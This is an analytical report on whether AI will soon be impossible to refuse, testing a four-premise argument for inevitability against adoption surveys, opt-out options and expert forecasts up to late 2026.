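# Will AI soon be impossible to refuse? Forecasts, lock-in and the case for doubt

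## The claim that people will soon have no choice about AI

Since late 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, artificial intelligence (AI) has spread from research laboratories to offices, schools and phones. Some technologists, executives and journalists claim that within five or ten years AI will shape most of daily life, that refusing it will then be impossible in practice, and that people who hesitate today only lose their chance to influence what happens. This claim combines a forecast with advice to get involved now, and the advice depends on the forecast being right.

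David Vivancos, an entrepreneur in Madrid, gives one of the bluntest versions of this claim in a short essay (Vivancos, 2026). He wrote it in January 2026 for Elon University's survey of technology experts, which Anderson and Rainie (2026) published that April as *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*. Vivancos expects AI to influence most aspects of daily life in ten years, and probably in fewer than five. He calls resistance an "illusion of 'choice'" and compares it to resisting the evolution of language. People who are still debating whether to accept AI, he writes, "will forfeit their opportunity to shape how that acceptance unfolds."

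He expects early adopters to embrace AI before they have to. The gap between them and the resisters then widens until the two groups live in what he calls "parallel realities". Eventually, economic collapse, the departure of talented people and weak security make refusal too harmful for anyone to sustain, however strong their convictions. He calls this stage "forced adaptation", and he expects the holdouts to adopt AI hastily and badly and to remain followers for good.

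Vivancos runs MindBigData, an AI data company. It shares its name with a collection of brain-signal recordings that Vivancos and Cuesta (2022), in *MindBigData 2022*, offered to researchers who train software to infer from them what a person is doing or thinking about. So he knows the field and also gains if AI spreads.

The same is true of other people who make the claim. IANS's *Rejecting AI like rejecting electricity* (2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told ministers from the G20 group of large economies that using AI was "not negotiable", and that a country without it would be making about the same mistake as one that had refused electricity a century ago. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, told the same meeting that being left behind was the "single worst outcome". Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders* reports that the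 American hosts hoped to persuade the ministers to join a pact for light regulation. In May 2026 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, told graduates in Arizona that AI would shape the world and that the question was whether they would have shaped AI. Part of the audience booed, according to Fox Business's *Eric Schmidt met with boos during University of Arizona commencement speech*.

People who don't sell AI have reached similar views. Fast Company (2025) judged that most people will not be able to opt out, "at least at the current rate". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Most of you are rejecting AI*, told readers of the business magazine Fortune that they were running out of time.

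### What the words cover

AI is a loose name for software that does things people would otherwise do by judgement, such as recognising a face, scoring a loan application or forecasting rain. Engineers mostly build it by machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to many examples instead of following hand-written rules. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text, images or computer code in reply to a request in ordinary language. An AI agent is a generative system with tools and permission to act. A person gives it a goal, and it works through the steps, for instance by searching the web, running programs and sending messages, and adjusts as results come in.

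Vivancos's claim covers all of these, old and new, so it is easier to defend than a claim only about chatbots, since banks and email providers used machine learning for years before ChatGPT existed.

Capability, adoption and dependence are also different things. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested. Adoption is how many people or organisations use AI, and for how much of what they do. Dependence is how much they would lose if it went away. Suppose a hospital buys software that reads X-rays as well as a specialist does. The software has that capability from the first day, but adoption is low if the radiologists consult it for only one scan in ten. If every radiologist can still read scans unaided, the hospital hardly depends on the software, and a day's outage does little harm. But if, fifteen years later, the radiologists have retired and nobody has been trained to replace them,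 the same outage would close the department.

Workers do not always use the AI tools their companies provide. Lichtenberg reports a survey by the software company WalkMe of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries. In the previous 30 days, 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools and done the work by hand, and another 33% had not used AI at all. Lichtenberg combines these figures to conclude that roughly eight in ten are avoiding or rejecting AI. That seems too strong, because someone who bypassed the tool once may have used it for many other tasks. The share who had not used AI at all is a better measure of refusal, and it is still a third of the workers surveyed.

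### The argument in four premises

Neither Vivancos nor the executives set out an argument step by step. Put in order, the claim seems to need the following:

1. AI will shape most of daily life within a few years.
2. As other people adopt AI, refusing it becomes too costly.
3. Nobody can then undo the change.
4. So whoever waits loses any say in how it happens.

Together, these four premises imply that people who hesitate now will soon have no real choice about AI. Dropping them one at a time shows that all four are necessary.

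If AI takes forty years to reach most of daily life, someone who hesitates in 2026 has decades to watch how it goes for others, and hesitating looks more like prudence than like giving anything up. AI could also spread fast but remain easy to refuse. Most households own a television, and a household without one loses very little. People who disliked AI could likewise go on without it, even if it were everywhere.

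Suppose refusing AI does become expensive, but people can reverse the change. A worker who gives in and uses AI in 2029 can stop in 2032, and a country that regrets handing its benefits office to software can hire clerks again. Hesitating would then lead to only a few bad years. For Vivancos's claim to hold, the change has to be irreversible, at least in the sense that undoing it would take more money or time than anybody will spend.

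Finally, suppose AI arrives fast, refusing it is ruinous and there is no way back, but people who held out can still vote on the rules, bargain over them and go to court. They would have no choice about living with AI, but would still have a say in what that life is like. People in rich countries are in roughly this position with electricity. Hardly anyone refuses it, and governments regulate its safety and often its price.

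With fewer premises, the argument supports only weaker conclusions, though some are still useful. If AI spreads fast and refusing it starts to put people at a disadvantage, they have a reason to prepare for that. If the change is also permanent, they have a strong reason to care about the rules. Neither is a reason to believe that they will lose their say if they hesitate.

An argument that needs four premises to be true is also less certain than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being right, and the four were independent, the chance that all were right would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. They are not independent, since fast adoption would put people who refuse AI at a greater disadvantage, which would make the change harder to reverse. The combined chance is therefore probably higher than 41%, though it cannot exceed 80% if each premise has an 80% chance. These numbers are only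 illustrative, but they show why someone can find each premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

Vivancos's essay supports the premises unevenly. He gives dates for how soon the change will come but no evidence for them, although most of the experts who answered the Elon survey also expected AI to play a much larger role within ten years. The disadvantages of refusing that he lists mainly affect countries and companies. A company can lose its best staff to a rival and a country can fall behind in security, but neither applies to a retired teacher who doesn't want a chatbot. Whether she could keep refusing would depend more on whether her bank, doctor's office and relatives still answered the phone. He describes the latecomers' position behind the leaders as permanent, but he only suggests that adoption itself is irreversible, by comparing it with language.

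That comparison is weaker than it looks. A language changes through the habits of millions of speakers without anyone deciding how, but companies and governments buy AI systems under contracts they can cancel, though doing so may be difficult or expensive.

The weakest step in the argument is the "so" in its last premise. Even if AI spreads fast, is hard to refuse and is permanent, people who wait could still have a say. The argument also needs the premise that influence over AI belongs to the people who use it early. Early users do have some influence, because companies design products around the customers they have, and early users' habits can become everyone's. Lichtenberg makes a similar point about offices, where he thinks the workers and companies now learning to use AI are setting a standard that others will have to meet. But paying for a chatbot does not give a person a vote on how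 its maker trains it. And a parliament that spends a year debating whether to allow AI in courts is helping during that year to decide how AI will enter them, so debating does not seem to forfeit influence. In the same Elon report, the Italian ethicist Andrea Lavazza argues against passively accepting "technological inevitability".

### Three choices

Much of the confusion comes from treating "choice about AI" as one thing. A person may want to choose:

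- whether to use AI;
- whether to avoid exposure to it, meaning the effects of AI that someone else has chosen to use;
- whether to help set the terms on which people use it.

Vivancos moves between these without marking the change. His example of the hermit who cannot escape AI-assisted weather forecasts illustrates exposure, while "forced adaptation" concerns use and the forfeited opportunity concerns the terms. Each may be a loss, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

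Rader's essay *AI Everywhere*, subtitled "Opting out has become impossible", argues similarly. It grants that people can still choose not to open ChatGPT but warns that they are losing this choice. Its examples, however, are phones that touch up photographs, email services that filter spam and navigation apps that estimate traffic. These are good evidence that AI is hard to keep out of one's life, but none of them makes it harder to avoid opening ChatGPT.

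Rader's own experience with the writing tool Grammarly shows how a person can become a user of AI without deciding to. Rader, who is dyslexic, started using it years ago as a spelling and grammar checker, and its maker has since turned it into an AI writing assistant. In *The AI Bargain*, another essay from the Elon survey, Graeff expects AI to spread mostly this way, with companies building it into nearly every digital system even though few people demand it. If Graeff is right, it will become harder to distinguish using AI from merely being exposed to it, and people who want to refuse AI will first have to find out which systems contain it.

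*Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* (Kane, 2026) takes its standard for a real opt-out from medical research. Before a study begins, researchers tell participants its purpose, procedure and risks and what will happen to their data, and participants can usually withdraw whenever they like. Consumer technology falls far short of that. Someone can switch off location tracking in a social media app while a taxi app keeps recording their location, and companies can combine data from different sources to fill the gap. Giving up the smartphone would work better, but it can cut a person off from the people around them. That loss is part of what this report calls the price of refusal, meaning the money, time, work or access a person gives up by not using AI.

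Kane nonetheless holds that people keep a say in the collective future even where fully opting out seems impossible. One of Kane's examples is rideshare drivers in California, who have begun to organise against self-driving cars and press for more regulation. It is too early to treat them as proof that refusers can win, but they show that people can refuse a technology and still try to influence the terms on which it is used.

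Even Altman makes the same distinction when he speaks to governments. He told the G20 ministers that they had to use AI, but in the same conversation he said they could regulate it differently and could build data centres or rent them. He expected countries to use AI "in very different ways", some of which his company might dislike. He therefore treats the use of AI as settled but the terms as largely open, which is a much weaker claim than Vivancos makes. His remarks were also about countries, and a government can use AI in its tax office without requiring every citizen to talk to a chatbot.

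### Four meanings of "dominates"

The forecast that AI will "shape", "influence" or "dominate" daily life has a similar problem. "AI dominates daily life" could mean that:

- most people use it often;
- people can hardly avoid it;
- people depend on it, so that its absence would do serious harm;
- it is in charge of decisions, with no person effectively able to overrule it.

Wide use and dependence do not always go together. Most people use or hear background music, but nobody depends on it. Nearly everyone depends on the software that balances an electricity grid, though few people ever think about it. A forecast can therefore be plausible in one sense and far-fetched in another, and surveys do not always separate the two. Anderson and Rainie asked their experts how much of human activity AI would come to "influence, guide or control". Someone who expects AI to suggest what people watch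 in the evening could honestly give the same answer as someone who expects it to run the courts.

### A hermit, an employee and a job applicant

Vivancos's hermit lives in the wilderness and still benefits from AI-predicted weather. Weather agencies already use AI in this way. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI system that produces 51 slightly different forecasts at a time since 1 July 2025 (ECMWF 2025), and NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, has put its own AI-driven global models into service. A hermit with a radio is therefore exposed to AI, but is still entirely free to choose not to use it, and loses nothing by not having a chatbot.

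The forecast also shows little domination. AI is common in weather forecasting and hard to avoid, but the European centre runs its AI system alongside the older one, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics. ECMWF (2026) states that the aim is to combine the two methods rather than replace the physical one, and one of NOAA's new systems is also a hybrid. If the AI failed, forecasters could fall back on the physical method, probably with some loss of accuracy. The hermit can also still decide whether to go out in the rain. Vivancos's other example, emergency services coordinated by AI, is more serious. If the hermit breaks a leg and software determines the order in which rescuers set out, exposure to AI could matter a great deal. The hermit would have the same say in that order as anyone else in the district.

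Employees are in a different position, because someone with power over their income wants them to use AI. *Not everyone wants to use AI* (Bekele, 2025) describes Noella Williams, who worked as a social media coordinator until July 2025 and wrote around 15 posts a day. Williams objects to AI because of its environmental impact. Her employer encouraged her to write the posts with ChatGPT but never formally required it. She could refuse, but she would still have to produce the same number of posts, which made the tool hard to avoid.

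An employee who refused a direct order to use ChatGPT would risk losing the job, but the order would at least be in the open, where a union could contest it. A quota is less obvious. If a manager sets the daily target at what a person with ChatGPT can produce, the job depends on ChatGPT, even if everyone in the office can write a decent post unaided. In both cases the employee's dispute is with the manager, who set the requirement and can change it, rather than with the software.

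A job applicant achieves almost nothing by declining to use AI. If an employer's software ranks 900 applications and its staff read the top 50, an applicant who has never used a chatbot is ranked like everyone else. She can avoid the ranking only by not applying, and only if she knows which employers use it. By Kane's standard she has not consented, because nobody told her how the ranking worked and she can withdraw only by giving up her chance at the job. The experts in Anderson and Rainie's report expect AI to narrow people's control over their own lives in areas including hiring and lending.

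Software makes the final decision about the 850 people whose applications nobody reads, and it would do so even if only one employer in twenty used it. AI can therefore determine a decision that matters a great deal to someone long before its use is common. If a recruiter reviewed the rejected applications and could reinstate some, the applicants would still be exposed to AI, but a person would make the final decision.

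The idea that early adopters get to shape what happens is also hardest to defend in the applicant's case. Using ChatGPT every day since 2022 might help her write a smoother letter, but it would give her no more influence over the ranking rules than an applicant who had never used it. Either applicant would have to persuade the employer to change the rules or a legislature to require a human reader.

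## How far AI has entered daily life by late 2026

Researchers have measured fairly well how many people use AI and how often, at least in the United States. They have some evidence on whether people can avoid it, but much less on how far people depend on it or how often it makes the final decision. Nearly all the good figures are for generative AI, because people can tell a pollster that they use ChatGPT but usually don't know when software has ranked their job application.

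### How many people use it

The most detailed figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that economists have run since 2020. It has included questions about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts the share of these adults who use generative AI for any purpose at 44.6% in August 2024 and 61.8% in May 2026. The share rose every quarter, by about two and a half percentage points on average. Over the same period, the share of workers using it for their jobs rose from 33% to 45%, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

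Each round covers about 5,000 people. The survey company Qualtrics recruits them from a panel of about 15 million who answer online questionnaires for small payments. They are therefore not a random sample, and people who join such a panel may be more at ease with computers than other people. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) explain that they invite people so that the sample matches the population on sex, age, education, income and other traits, and weight the answers to correct any remaining mismatch. They also copy many of their questions from the government's monthly employment survey. Their results are close to official figures even on matters they did not adjust for, such as how long people have been with their employer. Their estimate of ChatGPT use is also close to that of a survey that chose households at random by address and included people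 without internet access.

That makes the 62% fairly trustworthy, but the survey excluded everyone over 64, so the 38% who don't use AI don't include older people who don't want a chatbot. Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound, since respondents can only report AI that they recognise. Someone whose email program finishes their sentences may sincerely report that they don't use AI.

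Other American surveys give different numbers for work. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 employees. Half used AI in their work, up from 21% in mid-2023, but 28% used it at least a few times a week and only 13% used it daily. Chalfant's *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (2026) reports a separate two-year study, in which Gallup took part, that found 28% using AI at least weekly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) compares three surveys of AI use at work, one of which shows a recent fall.

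Counting firms instead of people gives a much lower figure. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, when about 41% of workers were using generative AI for their jobs. Both figures can be right, because a simple count of firms gives a bakery with four staff the same weight as a bank with 40,000, and employees can use a chatbot at work without their company adopting AI.

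Nearly 90% of American users told pollsters that they used generative AI every week, but only about a quarter used it every day, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. If those shares hold for the 62% of working-age Americans who use generative AI, more than half of all working-age Americans use it weekly and about 15% use it daily. Vivancos's forecast that AI would reach most people has therefore already come true for this group if weekly use is enough, but it is far from coming true if the standard is daily use, at least for AI that people use knowingly.

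### Why so few working hours involve AI

The survey's economists also estimate how much working time involves AI. The last three rows of this table come from *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog.

| Measure, United States, ages 18 to 64 | Second half of 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 45% | 62% |
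| Workers who use it for their job | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours in which they used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours they say it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Although 45% of workers use AI, it assists only 6.3% of working hours. The first figure counts someone who asked a chatbot for one email the same as someone who has it open all day. The second reflects how long people use AI, as a share of all working hours, including those of people who never use it.

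Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* how they calculate the share of work hours assisted by AI. Workers who used AI in the past week report whether they did so on one workday, several or all of them, and roughly how long they actively used it on those days: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four. Someone with a 40-hour week who used AI for 15 minutes to an hour on all five days would have used it for between 1.25 and 5 hours. The economists would take the midpoint, a little over 3 hours, or about 8% of the week. Everyone who didn't use AI that week counts as zero.

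According to the table, 39.2% of workers used AI in the past week, and it assisted 6.3% of all workers' hours. If users and non-users work similar hours, AI assisted about 16% of users' hours (6.3 divided by 39.2), or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week.

Even in computer and mathematical jobs, where adoption is highest, AI assisted only 15.1% of hours in the spring of 2026. The share was 9.2% in late 2024, and it fell from 11.9% to 9.7% during 2025 before jumping, so the latest figure may be partly noise. It may also understate what AI does in these jobs, because a programmer who spends ten minutes instructing an AI agent that then works alone for two hours has actively used AI for only ten minutes.

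The FRED Blog concludes from these trends that more workers are using AI and, more doubtfully, that existing users are relying on it more heavily. Bick and colleagues found that the average weekly time people spend using AI, among those who use it, has stayed flat for work since late 2024 and risen only mildly for private use. Most of the growth in AI-assisted hours therefore seems to come from new users rather than from existing users spending more time with it.

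The time that workers say they save is also a rough guide to dependence, since it is part of what they would lose without the tools. It averages 2.2% of working hours across all workers, or about 53 minutes of a 40-hour week. The figure rests on respondents' guesses, and whether the saved time raises firms' output is disputed. It also leaves out losses that would appear only years later, as in the case of the radiologists who retire without successors. But a saving of this size doesn't suggest that American workplaces as a whole would stop without chatbots in 2026.

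### Widespread but shallow

Bick and colleagues surveyed workers to find out which parts of their jobs involve AI. They used O*NET, a government-sponsored database that lists about 2,000 work activities, such as preparing research reports or driving trucks, and rates how important each one is in each occupation. Because 2,000 items would be too many for a questionnaire, the economists asked workers their occupation, showed them its ten most important tasks, and asked which of these they did. Workers who used AI on the job then ticked the tasks that it regularly helped with. Nearly 14,000 workers answered between August 2025 and May 2026, and they did 4.7 of the ten listed tasks on average.

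The economists call the result "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, weighted by size, at least one worker in five uses generative AI. But a majority of workers use it in only about 40% of occupations, and more than 70% of workers use it in only about 16%. Use is lower still for individual tasks. In a little over 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for it. That share is a majority in fewer than 3% of tasks and doesn't exceed 70% in any.

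An occupation can have a far higher rate of AI use than any of its tasks. Some 81% of computer programmers use AI for their job, but one may use it to write code, another to read technical documents and a third to prepare data. All three count as users, so a large majority of programmers can use AI even if fewer than half use it for any one of these tasks.

Reported AI use was highest for reading documents for technical information (61%) and preparing research reports (61%). No respondent reported using AI to drive a truck, prepare a treatment area for a patient or present a menu to customers. Among occupations, the rates were lowest for animal caretakers (5.3%), receptionists (7.6%) and practical nurses (10.4%). Anyone who forecasts that AI will shape most of daily life therefore has to explain how it will reach the many kinds of work where chatbots are barely used, perhaps through robots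 or software that customers use in place of staff.

AI's capabilities only partly explain why adoption differs between occupations. Before these data existed, economists had estimated which tasks a language model could speed up, and many used the estimates to predict where AI would spread. These "exposure scores" measure what AI might be able to do, not whom it affects. The better ones account for about half of the differences in adoption between occupations, but they are badly wrong for some clerical jobs. Using one widely used set of scores, Bick and colleagues calculated that 61% of medical secretaries and 54% of receptionists would be using AI, but found that only 17% of medical secretaries were.

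The economists suggest confidentiality rules, fixed procedures and the harm mistakes can do as reasons. They also point out that many of the occupations with more AI use than expected from their scores, such as special education teachers and chief executives, let people decide for themselves how to work. Some of the surprising results are uncertain because the study includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents. In a sample that small, a true rate of 50% could easily come out at 35% or 65%. A larger sample may not confirm that 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, but the broad pattern doesn't depend on that finding.

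### Why people doing the same work differ

Some people use AI across much of their work while others doing the same tasks hardly use it, and age and schooling do little to predict who will. Bick and colleagues found that the task accounts for about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding the worker's age, sex, race and education raises this to less than 13%. When the economists instead allowed each worker a general tendency to use AI more or less than others do, the figure rose to 44%.

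The economists think learning is part of the explanation. The first use of AI takes some effort, because a person has to find out what it does well and how to ask for it, but each later use is easier. They tested this in three ways.

First, they compared newer and older users in the same occupations. People who were already using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than people who had started since. This is weak evidence by itself, because early adopters are probably keener to begin with.

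The second test tries to get around that problem. Two people in the same broad line of work can have different tasks, and one may happen to do more of the kind for which other people use AI. The economists used those other people's habits, rather than the workers' own enthusiasm, to predict how much AI workers would use for all but one of their tasks. Workers with higher predicted use were also more likely to use AI for the remaining task. When the share of a worker's other tasks done with AI rose by ten percentage points, the chance of using AI for the remaining one rose by five to seven points.

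The third test used the same method to examine how AI use at work relates to AI use at home. Workers whose tasks led them to use AI on the job were about 50 percentage points more likely to use it in their private lives, though the estimate has a wide margin of error.

Both of the later tests assume that people who like AI don't move towards AI-friendly tasks within their line of work. That is unlikely to be entirely true, since a marketing assistant who enjoys new software may well volunteer for the data analysis. The economists could not rule this out by comparing people in narrower occupations, because the tasks within each one were too similar for the method to work. Learning probably explains some of the difference between workers, but how much is uncertain.

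The third result still matters for refusal because, if it is roughly right, people do not make separate choices about using AI at work and at home. Someone who starts using a chatbot because their job seems to call for it is then much more likely to use one to plan a holiday, so a manager's preference can lead to private use.

### Outside the United States

The United States is ahead of most places, so its figures are a poor guide to the world. In a survey of senior executives in seven countries, carried out between May and July 2026 and tracked by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, American firms reported the highest adoption and firms in Mexico and South Africa the lowest. The other four countries, the United Kingdom, Germany, Australia and Canada, are all rich. A survey of executives in seven countries also can't show how most of the world's people use AI.

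The Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action* describes a British Ipsos poll of individuals in which half of respondents had used AI tools in the past 12 months and 26% used them weekly. The comparison with the United States is rough because the American economists ask a different question and leave out older people, so the gap between the two countries may be smaller than it looks. Regular users in the British poll were more often young, male and well paid, so it is risky to assume that everyone is adopting AI at the same pace.

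### What people think they can avoid

In a poll of 2,055 UK adults, 42% said they deliberately limited how much AI they used, including some who were positive about it (King's College London, *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, 2026). Deltapoll ran the poll between 12 and 15 June 2026 for a study of public pushback against AI (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026, in *AI*). The most common reason for limiting use was worry about privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference for existing ways of working (22%). Generation Z, the youngest adults, were more likely than older groups both to use AI regularly and to limit their use.

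"Limiting" could describe someone who has never opened a chatbot or a daily user who won't paste in medical records, so the 42% can't all be counted as refusing AI. The figure does show that people can refuse AI in part, which those who divide people into holdouts and adopters tend to overlook. Devlin and colleagues also found that lack of skill did not explain people's rejection of AI. This complicates the American explanation based on learning. Bick and colleagues could not observe workers' beliefs about AI, and some of the people they describe as facing the effort of learning may have learned enough to decide against it.

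Seventy percent of respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. This shows only what they believe, and most have probably never tried. Some will overrate the difficulty because they have heard so often that AI is everywhere, and others will underrate it because they don't know that a lender or an insurer has used AI on their case. The figure also combines two very different answers. Avoiding AI is difficult for some people when it takes twenty minutes in a settings menu, but it is impossible for a job applicant who hasn't been told that the software exists.

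People who think they can't avoid AI may not complain or look for a setting that turns it off, and companies may then take their silence for consent. Devlin argues that people need to be able to choose when AI is applied to them and to opt out "where it matters". It is up to governments whether the law should guarantee that choice, but the survey is good evidence that most British adults don't feel they have it now.

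*AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, reports on a second British survey, of 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April 2026. It found that 48% would rather avoid technologies based on AI, while 43% agreed that they would use AI in the future and 26% disagreed. The 48% and the 43% could be entirely different people, so those two figures don't prove that anyone expects to use AI unwillingly. But even if all of the 26% are among the 48%, that leaves 22% of respondents who would rather avoid AI but don't rule out using it. This group may include both people who said they would use AI and people who were undecided.

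### What a person can switch off

A better test of whether AI can be avoided is to try using a product without it. *How to wipe AI from your life* (Schulz, November 2026) did roughly this for readers in New Zealand. One of them, Colette, had found that her iPhone had updated itself overnight and that AI was now summarising her messages and suggesting replies, none of which she wanted.

She can turn much of it down. On recent iPhones the controls are in the screen-time menu, under content and privacy restrictions, where most people wouldn't look first. On Samsung's phones the owner can switch off the AI functions one at a time. Another setting keeps the processing on the phone, which limits where the data goes but leaves the AI running. People who haven't yet installed the iPhone update can put it off to avoid a feature they never asked for, but they may then miss security fixes.

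Since 2024, Google has put AI-written answers called AI Overviews above many of its search results, and it offers no way to turn them off. Typing "-AI" after a search removes most but not all of them. But people can switch to a rival such as DuckDuckGo, which lets them turn off its AI features and has a separate search page without any. Switching takes a minute and is free, so people can avoid AI in search fairly easily even though Google has no off switch. AI that is on by default on a phone may be harder to avoid, because the owner has to find every setting and check them all again after each update.

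Whether users can opt out of AI in email and social media depends on the company and the feature. Briceño (2025) reported that Google and LinkedIn let users opt out of AI features that could draw on their emails or public profiles, while Meta's AI tool had no such option. In office software, an employee who wants to opt out may not control the settings, because the employer's administrator normally decides which features are on for work accounts. Employees who can turn off AI suggestions will still receive documents that colleagues wrote with them.

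People also confuse several kinds of opt-out. Switching off an AI feature stops it from appearing. Refusing to let a company train its AI on one's documents, or sell or share one's data, leaves the feature in place. *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, covers both features and training and offers only "some options for control". The data opt-outs can be hard to find. *AI firms use same deceptive opt-out tactics as data brokers* (2026), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), another rights group, describes the group's study, which found that Google, Meta and OpenAI did not clearly link to their data-sharing opt-out forms from their home pages or privacy policies.

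All of this assumes that people know which of their tools contain AI. EFF's *Privacy considerations with AI tools* says the first step is to find out, and warns that this can be hard with an app someone has used for years.

No setting removes AI from what other people make. According to Schulz, Netflix has disclosed that 300 shows on its service used generative AI, and the only way to avoid it is to choose directors who don't use it. Most viewers lose little from this, but they are still exposed to AI. Someone can therefore switch off every AI feature on their own phone and still be right to tell a pollster that they can't avoid AI.

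### Employers' demands and decisions about people

Being able to avoid AI matters most where someone else has power over a person's income or care, but the data is weakest there. None of the adoption rates above separates workers who chose to use AI from those whose employers required it. The Policy Institute at King's College London surveyed 506 decision-makers in British businesses with more than ten employees. Of these, 54% said AI was mainly assisting staff in their organisation, and 15% said it was mainly replacing them. The 54% could include decision-makers whose staff are not allowed to refuse the assistance.

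The task data suggest indirectly that much of the use so far is voluntary. If most American employers required AI for particular tasks, there should be tasks for which nearly everyone used it, but no task is above 70%. Adoption also tends to be higher among workers who have some freedom in how they do their jobs. However, these averages could hide requirements at individual workplaces. Bick and colleagues list the work environment among the possible reasons one worker uses AI more than another, and that environment includes how strict the employer is. If half the workers doing a task had to use AI and the other half were forbidden to, the average for the task would still be 50%.

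Even a count of company rules would miss workers like Noella Williams, whose workload made ChatGPT hard to avoid even though no formal rule required it. A useful survey would have to ask workers what would happen if they stopped using AI, and whether they could still meet their targets. Until researchers put these questions to a large sample, nobody can say how common compulsion is, and claims that AI has become a general condition of employment go beyond the evidence.

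Figures on AI use are an even poorer guide to its role in hiring, credit and benefits. The Real-Time Population Survey defines generative AI as AI that creates text, images, audio or video. Software that scores loans or ranks job applications doesn't fit that definition, and it may run without any employee thinking to report it. The 62% figure therefore doesn't measure how many people such software has turned down.

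The survey gives some indication of how many staff who handle other people's cases use chatbots. About a third of insurance claims and policy clerks use generative AI at work, as do 18% of bank tellers. It is rarer in medicine. Among workers whose job includes prescribing treatments, 5% regularly use it for that, and among those who evaluate the condition of patients or clients, 4% use it for the evaluation. These are percentages of workers, not decisions, so a clerk who uses AI to tidy up a letter counts the same as one who asks it whether to pay a claim. The claimant is unlikely to know about either use.

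The share of firms using AI could understate how many job applicants encounter it. In a hypothetical group of 100 employers, if 18 large ones use AI to sort applications and receive 200 each, while the other 82 receive 10 each, software sorts 3,600 of 4,420 applications, or 81%. We can't tell from Allen's 18% whether anything like this is happening, because the figure covers AI used for any purpose, and hiring may be a small part of that.

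To find out whether AI is making such decisions, researchers would need records from employers, lenders and agencies showing how many cases the software handled, how often staff looked at its recommendations, and how often they changed them. A benefits office where staff overturn one recommendation in ten is using AI as advice. If they overturn only one in ten thousand, applicants can't tell whether the software is almost always right or nobody is really checking it.

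## Forecasts of when AI will shape most of daily life

Premise 1 of the argument is a forecast that AI will shape most of daily life within a few years. Vivancos allows ten years at most, and probably fewer than five, but doesn't explain how he reached that estimate. Other forecasters do explain their methods, but some predict what AI will be able to do, some how much people will use it, and some how far it will influence decisions. One person can hold quite different views on these. An accountant might expect AI to be able to do all of a bookkeeper's work by 2032, but expect firms to use it for a third of their bookkeeping by then, and expect a person to sign off every set of accounts.

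### How far AI will influence decisions

The questions in the Elon University survey come closest to Vivancos's claim. Between 26 December 2025 and 12 February 2026, Anderson and Rainie invited more than 4,000 technologists, academics, executives, policy staff and critics of AI to take part. Only 386 answered at least one question, fewer than one in ten of those invited. Those who answered may well find the subject more urgent than those who didn't. Anderson and Rainie call the survey a "non-scientific canvassing", so its percentages describe these respondents and not experts in general.

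Most respondents (82%) expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within the next ten years. Another 13% expected this in 10 to 20 years (the report's summary wrongly says 20 to 30), and 1% after the mid-2040s. The remaining 4% expected modest change or none. The question had no option shorter than ten years, so the answers can't support Vivancos's "fewer than five". "Significantly larger" is also a modest standard, because AI's role in someone's life could double and most of that life could still be unaffected.

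A second question, closer to "most of daily life", asked how far AI would influence, guide or control people's activities and decisions by the period each respondent had chosen in the first question. Of the respondents, 19% said nearly all of them, 37% most, 24% about half, and 17% some but not a majority. The 56% who said most or nearly all may not all expect this within ten years, because nearly a fifth of respondents to the first question had not chosen that period. If the same people answered both questions, the share who expect it within ten years could be anywhere from 38% to 56%.

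The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025, is a more careful exercise. Its 339 experts come from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The researchers also survey members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, most of whom earned the name in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote down the reasons for their forecasts.

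LEAP asks experts how AI will compare with earlier technologies by 2040, though not what share of life it will influence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity, 24% with agriculture, and 11% with the rise of humans. That adds up to a 70% chance that AI will be at least as important as electricity. Many people would say that electricity shapes most of daily life, so on this reading the experts lean towards Vivancos's view of how large the change will be, although 2040 is several years after the latest date he gives.

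### How much people will use AI

LEAP's forecasts of AI use are more exact. Each expert gives a figure that they think the true value is as likely to be above as below, and the institute reports the median of these figures. In 2025 the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 10%. Experts also gave a lower figure that they thought the true share had a one-in-four chance of falling below, and the median of those was 9%.

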